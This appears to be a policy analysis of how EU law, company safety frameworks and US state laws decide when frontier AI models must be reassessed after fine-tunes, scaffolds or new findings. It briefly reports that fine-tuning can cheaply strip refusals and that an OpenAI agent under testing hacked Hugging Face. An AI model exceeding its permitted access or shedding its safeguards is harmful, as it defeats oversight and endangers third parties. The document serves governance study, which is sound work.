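A developer can promise to retest its model after someone else publishes a scaffold, but other companies could do some of the retesting. A downstream modifier may train the model further, and another company may build a product on the result. EU law gives each of these companies different duties. The developer of one of the most capable models must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life. A modifier takes on that duty only after a very large amount of further training. The company that builds a product must assess that product if it has a high-risk purpose, such as hiring. An ordinary user has no comparable duty.

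Most fine-tunes are far too small to make the modifier responsible. A modified model can therefore gain a dangerous capability that the modifier does not have to test for, and the original developer may not know the modified version exists.

### From the developer to the user

The AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them separately. The *provider* of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has some duties, such as having a copyright policy. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

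For products, responsibility depends mainly on what the product is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. The tool sends the system CVs with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model. If it gives all its staff a general assistant and some HR staff use it to compare candidates, its legal position is much less clear.

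A coding agent usually has no high-risk purpose, so its builder can add tools without triggering a new assessment under these rules. CERRE points out that the high-risk rules compare later changes with a first assessment, which general-purpose systems lack.

### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it has significantly altered how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The AI Act itself doesn't specify when this happens. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

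The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said it may revise the threshold as technology and the market change. CERRE still relied on the July 2025 text in June 2026.

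Suppose the invented model Alder took 3×10^25 operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10^25. If the security company's July fine-tune used 10^22 operations, it reached a thousandth of the threshold. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tune would cost roughly $14,000, and a modification at the threshold roughly $14 million.

If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

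| Compute used to train the original model | Threshold if the modifier knows this figure | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 (systemic risk) | 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 9×10^24 (no systemic risk) | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

In the second row, the threshold is about 90 times lower if the company modifying the model doesn't know the original model's training compute. The original developer must record its computing resources in the documentation it gives the AI Office on request. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines doesn't include training compute in its list of information for companies further down the chain.

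When counting compute for a model with systemic risk, a company includes the compute used to update the model and to generate any private synthetic training data. It doesn't have to include the compute used to train a stronger "parent" model that the modified model learns from. A modifier could therefore transfer skills that took a great deal of compute to develop and count only the compute used for the transfer.

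The one-third criterion can also conflict with the presumption of systemic risk. If another company adds 2×10^24 operations of training to the model in the second row, the total rises to 1.1×10^25, which is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the added training equals only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third criterion doesn't make that company a provider. The Commission could still decide that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the criterion is only indicative. If the original developer had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks.

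This difference applies to small changes too. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and expects a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess the model continuously. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the compute threshold applies only to downstream companies. If Alder's March update and the July fine-tune each used 10^22 operations, the developer's continuing duty to assess risk would cover the update, but the fine-tune would create no such duty for the security company.

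A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wanted a condition that many companies could check easily. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records knows roughly how much computing time it bought, but may not know how to measure a change in systemic risk. The Commission expects the high threshold to spare most companies the duties of a model provider. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. Commission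 vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, described legal certainty as helpful to everyone "from start-ups to major developers".

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed number of operations would cover light changes to a huge model but exclude heavy changes to a small one. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might reach the one-third threshold in 2025, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking", since companies may spend more on modifications over time. Heavy modifications like Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 could become more common.

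The weakest of the Commission's reasons is that it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. It concludes that the modifier should take over. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but the Commission's own research centre published a study by outside experts that casts doubt on this. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique that would let a provider predict the limits of how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would arrive soon.

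A developer can still make an informed estimate of what a modified model could do, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss before release. But such an experiment covers only the training methods and data the developer thought of, and a company that modifies the model may have better data for a particular field.

### Does compute track the change in risk?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the evidence suggests that it is a poor one for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Toolformer's fine-tuning improved performance on some tests as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would. Yet the fine-tuning would have needed more than 300 times the compute it used to reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning on scientific papers gave an even larger gain in maths and also fell well short of the threshold.

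Those results come from models that are several years old. The more recent gains, in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss and Cursor's coding work, came from larger efforts, so they don't show what a $14,000 fine-tune could do to a leading model. The gpt-oss result does show that training aimed at one subject can raise capability in that subject without much change in others.

Weakening a model's safeguards is probably easier than adding capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them, and the same is likely true of refusals, which are also learned. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also treated safeguards as probably easy to remove. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals still widens access to the model's existing capabilities.

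The amount of compute also doesn't indicate whether a change made the model more or less dangerous. One company could use 10^22 operations to train a model to forget how to make dangerous chemicals, and another could use the same number to train it to answer every question about them. The training method affects the amount of compute, too. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, so it needs less compute than updating the whole model.

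A regulator could instead compare the models' behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing both versions in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences. A fine-tune that raises a model by half a level in every area would score 2, as would one that raises it by two levels in only one area, although the second could be far more worrying. The researchers prefer this broad measure because general-purpose models are defined by their range. They accept that it is unsuitable for detecting improvement on only a few tasks, which is often how a dangerous capability would appear. Comparing answers to individual questions can reveal narrower changes, but only if the testers choose questions in the right field.

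The study also outlines an experiment that could show whether fine-tuning compute is a usable proxy for changes in a model's behaviour. Researchers would systematically vary the amount of fine-tuning across several models and measure how behaviour changes. A compute threshold would be set only if the relationship were strong enough. The study doesn't report any such experiment, and it deliberately leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

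The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide which modifiers should take on a model developer's full duties, because a company that can spend $14 million on training can also afford to evaluate the result. It shouldn't also determine whether anyone tests a modified model for dangerous capabilities, because rerunning a few automated tests costs much less than taking on those duties.

### Who can notice, test and act

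The company with the legal duty to reassess a modified model isn't always the one that can detect a new capability or act on it. Who can do so depends mostly on how the modifier or product builder gets access to the model.

| | Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Product built on the developer's interface | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice a new capability? | The developer and the customer | The product's builder and users; the developer sees only part of the system | Whoever runs the modified copy, and outsiders if its owner publishes it |
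| Who can test it? | The developer and the customer | The builder can test the whole product, and the developer can test the model | Anyone who has a copy and enough computing power |
| Who can act? | The developer can block or delete the modified model | The builder can remove a tool, and the developer can cut off access | Each person who holds a copy |

When another company fine-tunes a model on the developer's service, the developer can inspect the training data and run the same safety tests on the new version as on the original. The developer may also be legally responsible for the result. The Commission says in a footnote that who modified a model must be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API" (through the developer's programming interface). If the developer counts as the modifier, the one-third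 threshold is irrelevant and the fine-tuned version becomes part of a model that the developer must already assess.

A thorough evaluation takes about a month, so a developer whose customers have made thousands of fine-tuned versions would have to rely on short automated tests and save the full evaluation for the few that look unusual. Cloud hosting makes reassessment harder still. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a customer that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service hosting models from several developers. The customer has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer. It may also be able to move the fine-tuned model to another host or its own computers, where the first host can no longer monitor it.

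When a company builds a product on a model's interface, the model's weights stay the same, but the company may add a scaffold, private documents and tools. The developer sees the requests that reach its servers, but it may see a request to use a tool called "update_record" without knowing whether the record is a shopping list or a hospital prescription. CERRE concludes that a provider with a large customer base may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor every use.

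The builder knows the whole product best, but it normally tests only whether the product does its job. It may also depend on several suppliers whose changes affect one another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to another, which sets the alarm level for monitoring patients afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The supplier of the first system can't detect this in its own tests, so the hospital or the alarm system's supplier has to test the two together.

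Once somebody reports a problem, the builder can remove a tool the same day, and the developer can quickly limit or close the customer's account. With one update to its safeguards, the developer can also protect every product that uses the hosted model.

Outsiders can more easily test models with openly released weights than hosted ones. A university can fine-tune a downloaded model, examine its internal workings and publish the results without asking permission. The original developer can do the same with a modified version if the modifier publishes it. But nobody has to search for modified versions under the one-third threshold, and many stay on private computers.

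The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to recall a model. If the model is hosted, the provider can comply by switching it off. If the model is open, the provider can remove the official download, warn users and ask other sites to delete their copies, but it cannot delete copies that people have already saved. Those people may also have a right to share their copies, because the Act's open-source exemptions apply only to models whose licence lets anyone modify them and pass them on. The licence may include reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses, but these are unlikely to stop someone planning an attack.

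Websites that host open models could limit the harm from a dangerous fine-tune by removing it, which would make it harder for casual users to find. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes such platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's site remains the provider.

Reassessing an open model after release is still useful, but it leads to different measures. If Alder turns out to be good at finding flaws in factory software, its developer can warn the software's makers so they can fix the flaws before attackers use them. The developer can also consider the finding when deciding whether to publish the weights of its next model. Any safeguard that depends on controlling the weights must be in place before the first download.

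### What information passes along the chain

The AI Act requires a model's provider to give more information to companies that build on the model than those companies must give back. The provider must give them documentation about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical details and training data, along with instructions for integrating it. The provider must also keep this information up to date. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

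The documentation should help builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Commission lists evaluation results only in the separate file that the AI Office and national authorities can request. A builder may therefore know which tasks a model is meant for, but not that the developer never tested it with a tool for running code.

Companies that build high-risk systems have a stronger right to information. Under Article 25(4), they and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help needed to comply with the Act. Schnurr notes that free and open-source suppliers are exempt from this duty unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't define exactly what the parties must share, and suppliers may want to protect trade secrets. If an agent chooses a web service while it is running, the operator of that service may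 not know that it has become a supplier.

Much less information has to go back to the original provider. CERRE finds no apparent direct duty to tell the original provider of an AI system that it has been modified. Builders can complain to the AI Office if they think a model's provider has broken the Act, but this right doesn't oblige them to report what they have discovered. Providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents. A new capability doesn't become an incident until it contributes to harm, so this duty can come too late to prevent the first case.

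EU legislators have since changed the rules on cooperation. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, lists cooperation duties under Article 25 among the compromises that the law preserves. The law also delays the rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028.

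Cooperation duties work best between companies that already deal with each other. A developer can ask a customer what tools it has added and offer to test the model with them. But the developer doesn't know whom to ask if a stranger has downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them.

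## When do rules and company policies for frontier models require reassessment?

The rules for frontier models, the most capable foundation models, are strictest when the developer itself releases something new. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer planning a change big enough to undermine its case for release must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the change. When someone outside the company finds a new capability in a model already on the market, the developer only has to respond within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own frontier model policy since 2023. The company began with fixed testing intervals and now issues a risk report every three to six months.

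### Light tests and monitoring under the EU code

The code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, combines frequent, light tests with an occasional full assessment. It applies to models with systemic risk, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025.

Measure 1.2 of the code covers lighter tests that a company runs at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The company chooses these points and may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, but it must describe and justify them in a safety framework that it gives the AI Office unredacted. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for a full evaluation.

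The developer of a hypothetical model, Alder, might run a set of hacking tasks every month and whenever it adds a tool or doubles the token limit. If the tests, monitoring or an incident raises concerns, the developer widens the assessment or does a full one. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable with a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, reusing any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

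Light tests make sense because no company could run a full evaluation after every change, but a poorly designed one can miss gains in capability. For example, a monthly test that keeps January's prompts, scaffold and token budget may detect the effects of the developer's own updates, but its score won't change when somebody invents a better scaffold.

Monitoring under Measure 3.5 could detect the scaffold. After release, the company must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects. Suggested methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, public leaderboards, joint research with universities, and watching software repositories and forums. The company must take these methods into account but does not have to use them all. If it builds its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products.

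Samwald and colleagues also require that a company normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market. Evaluators also get access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. With this access, the university laboratory in the Alder example could have tested a version that doesn't refuse requests, and might have found the flaw-hunting ability well before November.

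### Five grounds for updating a model report

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update, based on a new full assessment, when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the company itself listed as ending its case for release has come about.
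2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
3. The way people use the model or build it into AI systems has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment. For example, testers may have much better methods, or the old tests may turn out to be a poor guide to real use.

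Under the code's fifth ground, a discovery about an unchanged model can be a reason to reassess it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that question open.

The deadline for an update depends on whether the company deliberately changed the model. If it did, and the change calls for an update, the company must finish the full assessment and the report before making the change available. In every other case, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. It then gives the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days from a company acting in good faith if the company sends an interim report.

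There is also a fixed schedule. A company must send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

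All five of Alder's events could require an update. The March post-training and the code-running tool were deliberate changes, so the developer would have had to complete any necessary assessment before release. The student's scaffold changed what people could do with the model, and the university's finding contradicted the original assessment. The outside fine-tune is a less clear case because the security company had made a new model, but it was evidence of what Alder's weights could do after cheap further training. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the developer could have waited until its January assessment to consider the scaffold, the finding and the fine-tune.

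The exemption for unchanged capabilities is the weakest part of the six-month rule. A company can't know that a model's capabilities are unchanged without retesting it using current methods, and the code doesn't explicitly require this before the company claims the exemption. The rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, although customers may use it for years and outsiders may keep finding better ways to elicit its capabilities. The five grounds still apply to such a model, but they lead to a reassessment only if the company notices that one of them has been met.

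Incidents have much shorter deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. There is no deadline in days for a dangerous new capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act. The Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission, which gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model. But it relies heavily on what companies report, because a late update is hard to spot from outside. The public gets at most a summary of each report, and companies have to publish one only when that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

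### How Anthropic's testing intervals worked

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* or every three months. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold increase improves performance on the relevant tasks as much as quadrupling the training compute would. It resembles the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used for enhancements after training.

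In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first ran a quick assessment, on new and existing models as needed, to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order full tests at any time.

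Anthropic measured the elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Effective compute did not include them, since Anthropic defined it for the model that comes out of the main training run, before anyone adds better prompts or a scaffold. Compute-equivalent gain was a possible replacement, but it varies widely between tests. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied would alone have been enough to set off a fourfold trigger.

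A fixed testing schedule is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on what the model can do. Suppose that Anthropic finished its full tests in January, and in February somebody published a scaffold that improved the model as much as ten times the training compute would. The next full tests would not be due until July, unless the officer ordered them sooner. They would be due then even if nobody had invented anything useful since January.

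Anthropic missed its own deadline once in the policy's first year. It disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation, and it judged that the lapse posed minimal risk. Anthropic had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without first amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Three days matter little for safety, but without a fixed interval no one could say that the company was late.

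### From test intervals to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July.

| Version | Date | What sets off a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation gains |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months |
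| 3.3 | May 2026 | The same, with revised rules for analyses of individual models between reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a revised threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to cover every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each model, the company describes the evidence about the model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It also explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and reviews where its practice has departed from the previous report.

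Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than the models already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

The 30-day rule closes a gap in schemes that start at public release, because a company may use a powerful model for its own research months before selling it. But a better scaffold for an old model triggers neither analysis. The change can wait until the next scheduled report, which may be almost six months away. That report must present evaluation results for the old model, but the policy does not require new tests. Under version 2.2, by contrast, six months of improvements in elicitation could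 send an existing model back for full testing.

The second risk report came out on 14 August 2026, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest gap version 3.4 allows. On 12 November, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the August report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force.

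### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework links reassessment to deployment and sets no testing interval. It covers new frontier models and updates that are unexpectedly more capable. It also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the state of the art. Significant changes to how customers can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, are covered if they make the earlier assessment out of date. These cases would include most of what OpenAI itself does to a model, but the framework's examples don't include a discovery by an outsider.

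In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was still under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's response was broader than a new test. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered this agent.

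Google DeepMind initially set testing intervals much like Anthropic's. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also uses *alert thresholds*, scores set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the danger is and plans a response. These thresholds work only if the company tests the model again before it reaches the dangerous level.

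Google DeepMind calls dangerous levels of capability "critical capability levels". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels for machine-learning research as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing such a level before the end of 2027.

### State laws in the US

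California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. A company that heavily modifies someone else's model can therefore become a frontier developer in California without meeting the EU's one-third threshold. Alder took 3×10^25 operations to train, so the EU would presume it has systemic risk, but it falls below California's threshold.

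A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law thus lets these developers choose their own criteria, but requires them to state the criteria in advance and follow them.

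SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Because developers only have to pass on assessments, the state learns little from a company that has made none since its last summary.

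New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to the California law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. The main difference in timing is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California.

Companies don't necessarily include these duties in their own policies. Anthropic meets the requirements of SB 53 through separate compliance documents, partly because the law defines catastrophic risk more specifically than Anthropic's policy does.

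### A threshold for the pace of progress

Most triggers concern a single model, but one threshold in Anthropic's policy can also depend on how fast the company's models are improving. The pace matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than planned. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

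For the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. The doubling is measured against both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

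Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together make a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 81. More generally:

gain in one year = 9^(rate of progress ÷ normal rate)

The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

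METR published its findings on 5 November. From figures in the private report, it calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought the public version had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

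In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, against 81-fold for a full doubling. Current measurements are not precise enough to distinguish the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate for October 2026 was roughly 2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains from 17-fold to 729-fold. Anthropic could defend "less than 2" as a description of its central estimate, but readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to 2, or that the company thought it might have passed 2.

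Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described this as her own reading of the evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Declaring a threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Zinner's comparison of successive versions of its prospectus shows how its position changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the behaviour of its existing models.

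The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A company that acts on a forecast can reassess before it has more capable models. If it waits for a benchmark trend, it will reassess too late, because the trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. None of the other triggers in this section would have prompted Anthropic to act before it had the more capable models.

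Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast. The company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's forecast led it to a more cautious conclusion here, but a company could just as easily use a private forecast to explain why a threshold was still far away.

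It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' alignment and better internal attempts to break Anthropic's own safeguards. It also calls for outside review of the risk reports, but the detailed clause requires a full review only if a report covers a model over the threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model, it could argue that the clause doesn't yet apply. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications".

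### What outside reviewers can see

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' written policies and ranked Anthropic first, but these grades measure what companies promise. METR's reviews come closer to grading how one company applied its promises, and they have had some effect. After reviewing the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

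These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from the internal risk report and expected different terms for future reviews. For the November assessment, METR saw far more of the company's data but could publish less of what it found important. Anthropic has still opened itself to more criticism than a company that shows outsiders nothing, so counting its publicly known lapses is a poor way to compare it with competitors.

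According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic then raised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The gap lasted longer than the maximum interval between risk reports, so a regular schedule does not guarantee that each reassessment checks whether the safeguards are working.

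Under the policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of any risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. He also objects that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, so the most natural reassessment for a model like Alder would fall outside the report's core analysis.

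### Fixed triggers or company judgement?

Anthropic's best argument for dropping its original schedule is that the three-month interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and developing better methods. Anthropic also found that detailed instructions, such as a rule to spend 1% of training compute on elicitation, went out of date. Tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early.

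Anthropic cites competition to justify its 2026 policy rewrite. Under the earlier policy, it committed to safeguards that would keep its own models' risks acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separates the measures it plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

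Critics worry about who decides. In a forum discussion of the 2024 version, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant pointed out that the decision lay with a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the original policy had not fully specified any evaluation either, so the company had given up less than it seemed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the 2026 version, notes that the goals in the company's new safety roadmap are expressly not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

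A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised the definition of its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report describes. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The revision probably did not decide the August result, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic published the change with its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, an outsider can't easily tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment when the company is so close to the threshold.

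The case against full testing every three months is convincing, but it doesn't rule out all fixed testing dates. The EU code shows that companies can run simpler tests on a schedule and full assessments only when something prompts them. Anthropic's current policy sets a fixed date for the report but leaves the company to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable". Outsiders can therefore tell when a report is late, but not whether Anthropic should have published an analysis between reports.

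The table lists the main triggers in the rules and policies described here.

| Rule or policy | Trigger | Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.2 | Points that the company sets, such as a date, a rise in compute or a new affordance | At each point | Run light tests, and widen the assessment if the results call for it |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | A deliberate change that materially undermines the case for release | Before the change is available | Complete a full assessment and update the model report |
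| EU code, Measure 7.6 | Other grounds, such as an incident, a new use or a better test | A reasonable time after the company becomes aware | Complete a full assessment and update the model report |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | The passage of time, for the company's most capable models | Every six months, with three exceptions | Send the AI Office an updated report |
| EU code, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Send an initial incident report |
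| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The passage of time | Every three to six months | Publish a risk report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a significantly more capable model | At release | Publish an analysis of its risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | 30 days after the finding | Publish an analysis of its risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a change that makes the earlier assessment out of date | Before deployment | Assess capabilities and safeguards |
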